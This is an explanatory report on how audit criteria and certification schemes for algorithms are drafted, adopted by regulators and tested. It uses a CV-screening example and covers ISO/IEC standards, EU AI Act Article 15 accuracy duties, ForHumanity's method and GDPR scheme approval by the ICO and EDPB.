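# Audit Criteria and Certification Schemes for Algorithms: Drafting, Adoption by Regulators and Compliance Testing

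## What audit criteria and certification schemes are

An audit criterion is a requirement written so that an outside auditor can decide whether an organisation, or a system it runs, meets it. A certification scheme combines a set of criteria with test methods and rules for granting, using and withdrawing certificates. Manufacturers are familiar with this arrangement. In the European Union, for example, many makers of medical devices need an outside body's assessment before they can sell their products. In recent years, legislators and private organisations have been extending the arrangement to algorithms, meaning software that scores, ranks, recommends or generates content. Much of this software learns its behaviour from data, which makes it hard to certify.

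### A certificate for a CV-screening system

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants' CVs, and employers interview the applicants with the highest scores. Some of those employers have begun to ask whether the scores disadvantage women or ethnic minorities, and the company would like a certificate to show them.

Legislators make the law. The New York City Council, for example, passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. A regulator, usually a public agency, enforces the law, and in some fields it also approves certification schemes that private bodies write. Legislators and regulators don't usually write instructions that an auditor could follow line by line. The scheme owner, the body that writes and maintains the certification scheme, does this. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) wrote fourteen criteria for the New York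 law in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. One requires the company to define what counts as a positive outcome of the tool, such as an interview or a job offer. Another requires it to make somebody accountable for the risk of disparate impact, which arises when a tool selects one group markedly less often than another.

The company is the auditee. It may hire a consultant to find the gaps in its records and prepare the software, but the consultant cannot then award the certificate. A certification body audits the software against the scheme and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 17065, a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2012), bars a certification body from designing the product it certifies or offering consultancy to its clients, though it may explain a requirement or a finding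 to them. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or COFRAC in France, formally recognises that the certification body is competent and impartial, but does not certify the CV software itself.

Before the audit starts, the company and the certification body have to agree on the target of evaluation, the precisely bounded system or process that the audit covers. This choice affects which problems the audit can find. Lam and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that spreads its candidates over several pages, so that recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first. Auditors would miss that effect if they examined only the scoring model, but they might catch it if they examined the tool as recruiters see it.

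If the software meets the criteria, the company gets its certificate. The scheme may then require surveillance, which means repeating checks at intervals, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the software stops meeting the criteria. The certificate does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee, according to ISO/IEC 17000, the standard that defines the field's vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2020).

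### How an audit differs from an evaluation, an impact assessment or an inspection

People use the word "audit" for many kinds of scrutiny, including investigations by journalists who could only probe a system from outside. Certification uses it more narrowly. In the ISO/IEC definition, an auditor gathers information about an object and evaluates it objectively to find out how far it fulfils specified requirements, and somebody has to have fixed those requirements beforehand. ("Specified requirement" is the standards' broader term, which takes in audit criteria; they call the auditee the "client".)

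A model evaluation is a measurement, called testing in the same vocabulary. Suppose an evaluator finds that the CV software puts forward 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.75. That number is informative to an employer, but whether the software passes and what a certificate is worth depend on the criteria. The software would fail a criterion that requires a ratio of at least 0.8. It could meet the criterion that Lam and colleagues wrote, which only requires the company to disclose impact ratios for all disfavoured groups.

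An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit against criteria. Assessors ask whom a system might harm and how, and they produce a list of risks, ideally in order of priority, whereas an auditor must reach a finding on each criterion. An auditor can still use an impact assessment as evidence. Three of the fourteen New York criteria concern a risk assessment that the company must have carried out itself, and the auditor judges whether it did so properly.

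A regulator's inspectors differ from auditors mainly in their authority. Inspectors act under a statute and can start penalty proceedings, whereas a certification body works under a contract with the auditee and can at most refuse or withdraw a certificate. Writers do not always keep inspections and audits separate. Lam and colleagues, for example, count inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration among the models for an external audit.

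ISO/IEC also sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. If the CV company checks its own software, or has an outside consultant check it under the company's control, that is a first-party assessment. An employer that sends specialists to examine the software before buying it carries out a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessor must be independent of the company and have no such interest. Only a third party can issue a certification; a company's attestation about itself is called a declaration. Regulators count as second parties when they enforce product law, because ISO/IEC treat them as representing the product's users.

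*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) examines the European Commission's original proposal for the EU's AI Act. It points out that external auditors, though more independent than internal ones, see little of a company's internal processes and so have limited influence on how it designs its systems. Internal auditors see more but are at greater risk of colluding with the people they check. The Commission's proposal nonetheless let the providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves, partly because expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop.

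### Standards for the bodies that assess

Certification bodies and laboratories must themselves meet certain requirements. ISO/IEC 17065 requires bodies that certify products, processes and services to work competently, consistently and impartially. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2015) sets corresponding requirements for bodies that audit and certify management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs an activity. ISO/IEC 17025 (ISO/IEC, 2017) covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of testing and calibration laboratories.

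Buyers can easily confuse a product certificate with a management-system certificate. A company that sells CV-screening software could apply for either. The first would cover the software, and the second would cover how the company organises its development and risk management. A well-organised company can still sell software that scores women's CVs too low.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, arranges the standards in five levels. These run from the accreditation bodies, which work under ISO/IEC 17011, to the product or organisation being assessed. The levels in between contain general, field-specific and scheme-specific requirements for the certification body. The report identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk systems under the AI Act.

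This structure has a gap because ISO/IEC 17065 sets no requirements for schemes or for how their owners develop them. A certification body could therefore satisfy the standard while applying weak criteria. A draft revision of another standard, ISO/IEC 17067, does address scheme owners, but it contains only guidelines and allows for unwritten schemes (ISO/IEC, 2025).

### Limited and reasonable assurance

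Two auditors can apply the same criterion and examine very different amounts of evidence. Accountants describe this difference by distinguishing reasonable assurance from limited assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial information, bases the distinction on engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement.

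In the CV case, an auditor aiming for reasonable assurance might recompute the selection rates from the raw application records. The report could then state that, in the auditor's opinion, the company has calculated its impact ratios correctly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor might read through the company's own calculation, question its analysts, and report that nothing had come up to suggest that the ratios were materially wrong. The two statements may sound much alike to an employer, but the second is weaker, and the confidence it justifies depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked. The IAASB requires only that limited assurance raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" and leaves the rest to professional judgement.

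Some proposals for AI go beyond this pair. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a separate scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for outside assessments of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies.

### The analogy with financial audit

Much of the case for auditing algorithms rests on a comparison with financial auditing. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI systems*, a short statement by a non-profit that drafts audit criteria for AI, cites the record of more than fifty years of financial accounting and reporting. Lam and colleagues also model their procedure on the financial audit.

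Audits are attractive because they allow outside scrutiny while keeping company information confidential. Investors cannot go through a company's books, so an outside auditor checks them against public rules. An auditor could likewise examine the CV software on behalf of job applicants, who cannot do so themselves, and the company would not have to show its code to competitors.

The obvious objection is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved fraudulent accounts. In an article for Communications of the ACM, ForHumanity attributes the scandal to Andersen's lack of independence. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and it often helped to produce the evidence it then accepted. ForHumanity argues that the US Congress fixed this problem with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002,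 and concludes that an auditor should neither advise the organization it audits nor write the rules of the audit.

ISO/IEC 17065 also separates advice from certification, but it allows a certification body to own the scheme and so set the rules. BABL AI, the firm Lam and colleagues belong to, does this in practice, performing audits under the New York law using criteria that its own people derived. They can argue that practitioners know best what an auditor can check. But a firm that sets its own test has a commercial reason to make it easy. ForHumanity's argument is stronger, though ForHumanity has a stake in it because it writes criteria for other firms to audit against.

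Lam and colleagues also follow financial auditing in having the company test its own software and the auditor verify the results, just as a financial auditor checks accounts that the company has prepared. They argue that auditors who ran the tests themselves might be too close to them to judge their rigor, but concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

The comparison is weaker for the rules themselves. Financial auditors can use accounting standards that companies, courts and regulators have argued over for decades, while auditors of CV software have far less guidance. Experts still disagree about how to define fairness numerically, and even the selection rate depends on whether "selected" means getting an interview or getting the job. Lam and colleagues have the auditor judge the company's reasons for such choices, and two competent auditors could well judge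 them differently. ForHumanity admits in Communications of the ACM that the field is "more dynamic" than accounting or tax law, and plans to revise its criteria regularly. That is sensible, but each revision makes the criteria somewhat less predictable, and predictability comes first on ForHumanity's own list of what people need in order to trust a system.

The other weak point is that software and the conditions it works in can change after an audit. Financial auditors work on what the IAASB calls historical financial information, which concerns past events and conditions, and these do not change once the accounts are signed. The CV software, however, goes on to score people who were not in the test data, and the company updates it. Some systems also keep learning after release, so their behaviour changes without anyone deciding to change it. ISO/IEC 17065 obliges a certification body to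 make its clients report modifications to a product without delay, which works only if the client knows that the product has changed.

ForHumanity calls for an annual audit, as in financial accounting, which leaves long periods without outside scrutiny. Mökander and colleagues find monitoring after release more promising because the provider tracks the effects of the system's outputs, and they consider this especially important for systems that keep learning. *Frontier AI Auditing* also argues for continuous assurance.

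### Drafting, legal adoption and testing

A criterion passes through three stages. Someone first drafts it by turning a duty such as "do not discriminate" into conditions that an auditor can check. A legislator or regulator may then give it legal effect, for instance by approving the scheme it belongs to. An auditor then tests a system against it, and must retest the system if it changes. The order can vary. The New York City Council required audits of hiring tools before auditors had agreed on any criteria, and Lam and colleagues developed their criteria from the text of the law and their experience of testing such systems.

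## How a legal duty becomes a criterion an auditor can test

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". CV-screening software counts as high-risk, and the duty will apply to it from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contains no metric and no minimum score. An auditor who examined the software against that text alone could offer little more than an opinion. To turn the text into a criterion, somebody has to decide what the software must get right, for which applicants, how often, and what evidence would show that it does.

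ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), which appears to be the latest edition, describes one way to turn a legal duty into a criterion an auditor can test. ForHumanity has written more schemes since then, and its draft for employment software, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), keeps the same approach.

### Choosing and reading the duty

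ForHumanity's drafters usually begin with a statute. In AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, Carrier described how a group began reading the proposed AI Act word by word on 28 April 2021, meeting for two hours a week and later three. Anyone may join, see the draft criteria and comment publicly on any part of them until ForHumanity "locks" the audit. ForHumanity counted more than 3,200 contributors in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026). Contributors donate their time and their share of the intellectual property, according to ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards*, and ForHumanity licenses the finished rules to firms that use them for auditing or consulting.

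ForHumanity justifies its authority to write criteria by the openness of this process. Openness helps because outsiders can spot weak criteria and object to them. But few job applicants will spend three hours a week on a statute, and ForHumanity decides which suggestions to accept.

Article 15 shows why drafters have to read the law carefully. In machine learning, accuracy is the share of a system's predictions that are right, but the Act uses the word more broadly. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that the Commission's request for European standards for the Act defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform its intended task. A system can get a high share of its predictions right and still perform its task badly. They cite a skin cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population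 that a program that never reported it could score about as well.

The same thing can happen with CVs. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are qualified.

| Software | Qualified applicants put forward (of 100) | Unqualified applicants put forward (of 900) | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Version A | 60 | 40 | 920 |
| Version B | 90 | 110 | 880 |

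Version B makes more mistakes than software that rejects everyone, but it finds 90 of the 100 qualified applicants. Whether it is better than version A depends on how much worse it is to overlook a good applicant than to waste a recruiter's time, which can't be determined statistically.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices of this kind: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. If the scheme owner does not make these choices in the criterion, the company or the auditor will.

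### Fixing the target and naming who is responsible

Under ForHumanity's rules, the auditee defines the target of evaluation in its contract with the certification body. The auditee typically supplies a diagram of how data flows through the system, marks where the processing begins and ends, and justifies whatever it leaves out. It must not draw the boundary in a way that would mislead the public.

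For Article 15, the drafter has to decide whether the target includes only the score or also the cut-off that determines which applicants a recruiter sees. Versions A and B could be the same model with different cut-offs. An auditor who examined only the scores would find no difference, even though one version screens out four times as many qualified people as the other.

ForHumanity's draft for employment software narrows the target further by sorting products into fourteen categories of use, each with its own criteria. CV scoring falls under "Recruiting & Hiring", and a company whose target covers only that category can ignore the criteria for, say, monitoring employees. To get the certificate, the company must also meet either ForHumanity's general governance scheme or its scheme for the AI Act.

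Next, the criterion must specify who has to meet it. The AI Act places most of the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. The employer that uses it is a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and monitoring performance. ForHumanity's *EU AI Act* project therefore has separate schemes for providers and deployers.

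ForHumanity assigns many criteria to a company's Algorithmic Risk Committee or Ethics Committee. A small firm may instead give a committee's duties to one senior officer, through a formal letter that lists each criterion the officer takes over. The certification report must then note that this arrangement carries more risk. Naming the committee makes the audit easier, because the auditor can question its members and read its minutes. It also makes it harder for a company to claim afterwards that nobody had decided the threshold.

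### Stating the requirement

ForHumanity writes every criterion with "shall", "should" or "may", and each word obliges the auditee to document something different.

"Shall" marks a requirement that the company must meet to get a certificate. For example, Article 15 obliges providers to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, so a criterion could read: "The provider shall state the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use." The company then has to show the auditor instructions that contain the figures.

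"Should" marks a recommendation. If a criterion says that the provider should test the software separately on each employer's applicants, the provider can satisfy the auditor with records of those tests or with a document in which it accepts the risk of not running them and explains why it finds that risk tolerable. A provider could therefore decline every "should" in a scheme and still earn the certificate if it wrote down its reasons.

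"May" marks a free choice, such as whether to use recruiters' past decisions as the benchmark for who is qualified. The company must record its choice and the pros and cons, then manage the resulting risks.

The choice of verb in a criterion can matter more than the rest of the sentence. A drafter who is unsure whether companies can run a test will be tempted to write "should", which lets a company meet the criterion by writing a memo instead of running the test.

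The wording also has to work in more than one country. ForHumanity therefore uses the defined term "Relevant Legal Frameworks" to mean whatever laws apply where the system operates. A criterion might require the provider to report accuracy for every group that those frameworks protect. The drafters then do not have to rewrite the criterion whenever a legislature adds a group, but the auditor has to make a legal judgement about which laws apply.

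ForHumanity defers to local law even on principles it supports. Its manual endorses gender equality but commits the organisation to leaving it out of the criteria for any jurisdiction that does not hold the principle. The aim is to leave such questions to elected officials. This makes certificates harder to compare across borders, since two CV products with a ForHumanity certificate might have passed rather different audits.

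### Stating the evidence

Each ForHumanity criterion specifies the type of evidence that satisfies it. There are six types:

- an executed contract
- correspondence
- an internal log, register or database
- an internal procedure manual
- a public disclosure
- physical testing

Five of the six are documents or records. "Physical testing" is also a loose category, because an auditor may do it by examining records of past events, watching the company do something, or running a technical test.

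The method the drafter chooses is a minimum, because the certification body may substitute one that gives more assurance but not one that gives less. If the accuracy criterion tells the auditor to examine a procedure manual, the software can pass without the auditor seeing it score any CVs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* similarly list what the auditor should examine for each control, such as whether reviews in the past twelve months led to changes in policy.

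ForHumanity sets conditions on the documents used as evidence. A high-level policy does not prove that a company has implemented anything, and a procedure manual must be detailed enough to show that the procedure is up to date and in operation. For a contested decision such as an accuracy threshold, the auditor can expect minutes of the debate, papers that weigh the trade-offs, the conclusion, and a statement of the remaining risk. If the company has identified a way to reduce a risk, it must also show that it took that step.

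### Three drafts of the Article 15 criterion

A drafter who has taken these steps could still write very different criteria. The vaguest stays close to the Act:

> The software shall achieve an appropriate level of accuracy for its intended purpose.

An auditor can conclude from this only that the software seemed good enough to them. The maker of version A could report its 92% accuracy without mentioning the 40 qualified applicants it missed. An auditor who objected would have no rule to cite, so the maker would not have to change the software.

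A process criterion covers how the company reaches its decision:

> Before testing, the provider's Algorithmic Risk Committee shall choose the accuracy metrics and set a minimum score for each. It shall document why these choices suit the software's intended purpose and which alternatives it rejected.

The auditor can now reach a firm finding on whether the committee chose a threshold in advance and gave its reasons. The words "before testing" prevent the company from running the test first and then justifying whatever score came out. But the committee could set the minimum at 55% of qualified applicants, explain that employers like short lists, and pass version A unchanged. The auditor would then know that named people had thought about accuracy, but not whether applicants get accurate decisions.

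An outcome criterion covers how the software performs:

> On a random sample of the applications that employers received in the past twelve months, the software shall put forward at least 80% of qualified applicants, and at least 35% of the applicants it puts forward shall be qualified. Two recruiters who have not seen the scores shall decide who is qualified. The auditor shall establish both figures with 95% confidence.

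The second figure is needed because software that put everyone forward would find every qualified applicant. The confidence level means that software whose true rate is below the threshold has at most about a one in twenty chance of passing on that figure by luck. If the applicants in the table were the sample, version B would pass. It found 90 of 100 qualified applicants, so the auditor could be 95% confident that its true rate was above roughly 84%. The corresponding limit for the second figure is about 39%. Version A would fail. A version that found 85 of the 100 would also fail, because a true rate of about 78% could plausibly have produced that result. A later section covers how many applications an auditor needs.

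This draft supports the strongest conclusion, but a company can still meet it without making the software any better at telling applicants apart. The maker of version A could lower the cut-off until enough qualified people get through. The benchmark also relies on the recruiters' judgments, so software that reproduced their prejudices would score well. An overall threshold can also hide poor results for one group. If 20 of the 100 qualified applicants are over fifty, and the software finds 12 of them and 78 of the other 80, it finds 90 in all and passes, although it misses two in five of the older applicants. A drafter could prevent this by applying the threshold to each group. The AI Act already requires providers to document accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom they intend the system to be used.

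Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, take the word "persons" there to include single individuals. Two versions of the CV software might each find 90 of the 100 qualified applicants but miss a different ten, so whether one of those people gets an interview depends on which version the company happened to ship. An overall threshold would not reveal this. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that providers train several comparable models, measure how often the models disagree about each person, and pass the information to deployers.

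An outcome criterion can also measure the wrong thing. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) break the Act's duties down into controls on a company's processes and tests of a system's behaviour. The only test they list for accuracy is calibration, which checks whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a tenth of applicants are qualified, software that gave each applicant a 10% chance of being qualified would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. They do not present their list as exhaustive, but an auditor who treated it that way would miss most of what Article 15 covers.

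In Europe the process criterion will probably prevail. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no adopted standard, guideline or court decision explained what level of accuracy is appropriate. They expect prEN 18229-2, the standard on accuracy and robustness that CEN-CENELEC's committees are drafting, to cover how to select, measure and document metrics but leave the hard choices to providers. Their reasons are persuasive. High-risk systems range from exam scoring to medical devices, experts do not agree on acceptable error rates, and European standards bodies tend to avoid value judgments.

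A scheme owner could write a stronger criterion than a pure process one without choosing a universal threshold. Since providers must declare their software's accuracy levels in the instructions for use, the criterion could require the auditor to test whether the software achieves the declared level on a sample the auditor selects. A provider could still declare a low figure, but employers would see it before buying.

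### Piloting and revising

Drafters often discover a criterion's flaws only when somebody tries to use it. Public comment will catch an ambiguous word, but it is less likely to reveal that companies do not keep the records an auditor needs, or that two recruiters cannot agree on who is qualified.

ForHumanity's manual provides for comment on criteria before release and appeals afterwards, but not for a trial run. A certification body or an auditee that considers a criterion faulty can appeal to ForHumanity's executive team, and the Executive Director may convene a small expert committee. One question in the appeal is what would be in the best interest of humanity, which is much vaguer than the wording ForHumanity would accept in a criterion. An appeal has effect for one year unless ForHumanity extends it. Once a regulator has approved the criteria, only the regulator can change them, so mistakes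 become harder to correct.

Other projects have tested criteria on real systems. *AI Assessment in Practice* reports tests of its scheme's methods and metrics on real use cases. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) attempted to certify an open-source system that recognises emotions in an art installation, mainly using an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. A pilot for Article 15 would apply the outcome criterion to a few CV products before fixing the 80% threshold. If every product passed, employers could not use the threshold to distinguish between them, and if none did, companies would look for an easier scheme.

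### Binary or graded criteria

ForHumanity requires binary criteria. The auditee either complies with a criterion or does not, and no auditor may certify partial compliance. This makes certificates comparable, because an employer choosing between two certified CV products knows that both met every applicable requirement on the same list. It also leaves little to negotiate, since a company cannot make up for a failed accuracy test with excellent documentation or persuade the auditor to give it a higher score.

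ForHumanity adds that ambiguous criteria push auditors towards presuming noncompliance, since they are liable for what they certify. That may be true of auditors who fear a lawsuit more than losing a client, but those who want to be rehired have a reason to resolve doubts in the client's favour. Clearer criteria help in both cases because they leave less doubt to resolve.

Critics can object that binary rules turn judgement into paperwork. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guide shows how this happens. It divides the evidence of compliance with Article 15 into yes/no items and items that need an assessment in context. The yes/no items are documented accuracy and error rates, completed robustness reports, evidence of cybersecurity testing, and an alert system. An auditor can tick each one by checking that it exists. The items that need context include whether the accuracy thresholds suit the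 intended use and whether the system works reliably in real conditions. A scheme owner who accepts only yes/no questions will tend to choose those that are easy to answer.

Under ForHumanity's method, only the finding has to be binary. Certification bodies decide at their own discretion whether the evidence is sufficient, and ForHumanity gives them templates and guidance. Carrier defines a binary rule as one on which an outside auditor can say "with certainty" whether a company complied, but concedes that differences between uses create many grey areas.

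This reply preserves room for judgement but makes certificates somewhat less comparable. If one auditor accepts a two-page justification of the accuracy threshold and another demands twenty pages, both certificates look the same to an employer. The problem is smaller for an outcome criterion, because the scheme owner has already made most of the judgement publicly by choosing the number. Binary rules are therefore easiest to defend when the criterion contains a measurement. ForHumanity itself allows for a grade, because the company and the certification body can agree that the report will distinguish "sufficient" from "mature" compliance.

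### A four-level rubric and its first tests

The fullest graded alternative is a rubric from Carnegie Mellon University with four levels: Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), who present it in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, prefer "assurance" to "audit", which they associate with punishment after the fact, and they want assessors to return at several points in a system's life. The accounting firm PwC was one of the research's sponsors.

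The rubric has 41 categories, from the purpose of a system to its maintenance, and the assessor grades each one twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. On monitoring, for example, the outcome is Lagging if the company has no monitoring system and Basic if it has an incomplete one. It is Intermediate if the monitoring is comprehensive and people have assigned roles. The top grade also requires alerts and regular interviews with users and affected people. The next level up serves as the recommendation, so a company learns both its current level and what to do next, which is more than it would learn from a binary finding of noncompliance.

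Some of the boundaries between grades are unclear. Intermediate and Industry-Leading have almost the same description for whether a team has considered how the system will fit into existing business processes, except that Intermediate, the lower grade, leaves "some room for improvement". A company and its assessor could have trouble agreeing on which grade applies.

The rules for combining grades are much stricter. A single Lagging grade among the 82 gives the whole system the overall rating for failing baseline industry expectations, regardless of its other grades. If the assessor lacks the access needed to grade a category, the overall rating is even lower. In effect, the rubric has a pass mark, and a company just below it has as much reason to bargain as one facing a binary rule.

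Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. The first pilot exposed gaps in the interview questions, which they filled before the second. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their views on the method.

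The interviews revealed two problems that a check of accuracy alone would have missed. The document tool existed largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and a designer described it as something "no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool had no way to learn what effect it was having. The experts mostly thought the method sound and easy to learn, though three warned that assessors' skills or judgements might vary.

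The pilots are weak evidence for the grades themselves. The company had already abandoned the document tool, and members of the research team carried out both assessments. They collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so the outcome half of the rubric went untested. Under the rubric's rules, that lack of evidence would seem to put both systems in the lowest category, "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". Kim and colleagues also do not report whether two assessors working separately would give the same grades. An employer would need to know this before comparing a three with a four. One of the experts, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with choosing to undergo such an assessment.

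## How data protection regulators approve privately written schemes

Few organisations will volunteer for a demanding assessment unless somebody with authority recognises the result, which data protection regulators in Europe can do. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, a private body may write a certification scheme and ask a regulator to approve its criteria. The United Kingdom kept this arrangement in its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. Such a scheme could cover the scoring of CVs, because scoring them involves processing applicants' personal data.

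### What Articles 42 and 43 provide

Article 42 of the GDPR covers criteria and certificates, and Article 43 covers certification bodies, which must be accredited. Neither article limits the drafting of criteria to public bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK GDPR, says in its *Certification FAQs* that any organisation with enough knowledge of data protection in its industry may develop a scheme. A regulator can also write one itself, as Luxembourg's has done, but the ICO is not developing one.

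In the EU, a member state's regulator approves a scheme's criteria for use in that country. A scheme owner that wants recognition beyond that country needs approval from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit. An approved scheme becomes a European Data Protection Seal, and its certificates are recognised throughout the European Economic Area, according to the Luxembourg regulator, the CNPD. A company that processes applicants' data in France and Poland would then need one certificate instead of two. Europrivacy, a scheme that covers almost any kind of processing, became a seal in October 2022, according to its owner, the European Centre for Certification and Privacy (*Europrivacy*, 2022). In April 2026 the EDPB approved a version for organisations outside the area that receive personal data from inside it (PPC Land, *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval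 as a data transfer tool*, 2026).

A certificate covers a particular processing operation. The ICO's example is a bank that has its online banking certified, but not the rest of its business. The CV company could therefore get a certificate for the way it handles applicants' data, but not for its scoring model itself. Usually the employer would be the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the CV company would be a processor, which handles the data on the employer's behalf. Either can apply, though some schemes admit only one.

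The UK text of *Article 42 Certification* limits a certificate to three years. The holder can renew it, and the certification body must withdraw it if the processing stops meeting the criteria. Certification is voluntary and does not reduce the holder's legal responsibility or the regulator's powers. German regulators use LDA Brandenburg's *Requirements for Data Protection Certification Schemes* (2025) as a common basis for judging schemes. *Requirements* warns that the regulators may audit certified processing at any time and find it unlawful.

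Under Article 83 of the GDPR, certification is one of the factors regulators weigh when they set a fine. The ICO explains in *How do we apply for UK GDPR certification?* that it would probably treat a certificate as mitigating if the holder had followed the scheme and taken all reasonable steps to prevent the breach. If the holder had caused the breach by ignoring the scheme's requirements, the ICO might count that against it.

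### The ICO's procedure, from proposal to publication

According to the ICO's *How do we develop a certification scheme?*, a scheme owner starts with a proposal that describes what the scheme is about, which organisations and kinds of processing it covers, and how it would benefit the people whose data those organisations process. The owner must show that it knows the subject, the law and the accreditation system, or has access to people who do. Nobody involved in delivering the scheme may be under a relevant ICO investigation.

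The proposal must also include evidence of demand. This can be a consultation with likely customers or consumer groups, a business plan, or a change in law or technology that creates a need. If the ICO has already approved a similar scheme, the new one must offer "added value". The ICO reasonably wants to spend its time on schemes that organisations will use, but demand is hard to show when the criteria cover a new technology, because buyers seldom ask for a certificate that does not yet exist.

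If the ICO accepts the proposal, the owner drafts the criteria. They must pass these tests, among others:

- They are auditable, with clearly defined requirements and measurable outcomes.
- They set a standard for best practice and do more than restate the UK GDPR.
- They reflect UK data protection law and ICO guidance accurately, and cover every provision that applies within the scheme's scope.
- They require a precise target of evaluation and a reason for anything it leaves out.
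- They follow the data through the whole life of the processing and take account of its scale and risk.
- They address the processing itself. Criteria for an organisation's policies and governance must be there too, but cannot be the sole focus.
- They work for organisations of different sizes, including very small ones, where these are in scope.
- They fit with other standards, such as those of ISO.
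- They are likely to improve compliance and to benefit the people whose data organisations process.

The first two tests affect the wording of criteria most. The UK GDPR tells organisations not to keep personal data for longer than they need it. If a criterion for CV software only repeated this rule, the auditor would have to decide how long is too long. The scheme owner could instead write a criterion that an auditor can check against the database: "The employer shall delete the CVs and scores of rejected applicants within six months of the decision."

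The ICO approves only the criteria and leaves the methods for testing compliance, which go into a separate document, to the accreditation process. An employer can therefore learn little from its approval about how thoroughly an auditor will check. The ICO itself warns that cutting back the evaluation to save money makes a certificate less significant. The German regulators set a minimum for testing. LDA Brandenburg lists each legal requirement alongside the way the certification body must check it. For example, to check that an organisation collects no more data than it needs, the body must inspect databases on site, although it may look at a random sample.

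UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, then reviews the scheme at the owner's expense. It checks whether the criteria are measurable, deliver the right outcomes and were developed in consultation with the people they affect. It also requires a completed trial, which the ICO advises owners to run with several volunteer organisations. Once the criteria are final, the ICO publishes them on its website.

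ADISA (2023), which certifies firms that wipe and dispose of old computers, says it spent two years getting ICO approval of its standard and another year getting UKAS accreditation, and went through seven separate audits.

### What the EDPB changed in an Austrian scheme

To approve criteria, a national regulator in the EU must first send a draft decision to the EDPB, which has eight weeks to give an opinion once the file is complete and can take six more if the matter is complex. EDPB's *Opinion 15/2025 on the draft decision of the Austrian Supervisory Authority* (2025) concerns criteria that BDO Consulting, an Austrian firm, had written for processing of any kind. The Austrian regulator was ready to approve them and asked for the opinion on 29 April 2025. The file was complete on 17 June, and on 8 July the EDPB adopted its opinion, which listed dozens of changes for the regulator to pass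 on to BDO.

Some of these changes made the criteria easier to audit. BDO had told organisations to review their risk analysis "regularly", which the EDPB found too broad. The EDPB also objected to "for example" and "may" in the section on when a criterion does not apply, because an auditor could not be sure which conditions excused an organisation. It had BDO delete "systems" from the list of what organisations could submit for certification, since only processing operations qualify.

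In other places the draft was weaker than the law. BDO gave processors up to 72 hours, where possible, to tell a controller about a data breach, whereas the GDPR requires them to do so "without undue delay". The draft's transparency criterion seemed to require plain language only for children.

The longest list of changes concerns words of the GDPR that BDO had left out. BDO's criterion on data minimisation limited personal data to what was necessary, and the EDPB wanted the law's "adequate" and "relevant" included as well. The EDPB had good reason to ask, because a certificate that omits part of the law could mislead people. But "adequate" is no easier for an auditor to measure than "regularly", and the ICO tells scheme owners not to just restate the law. The added words help an auditor only if the owner also says how to check them.

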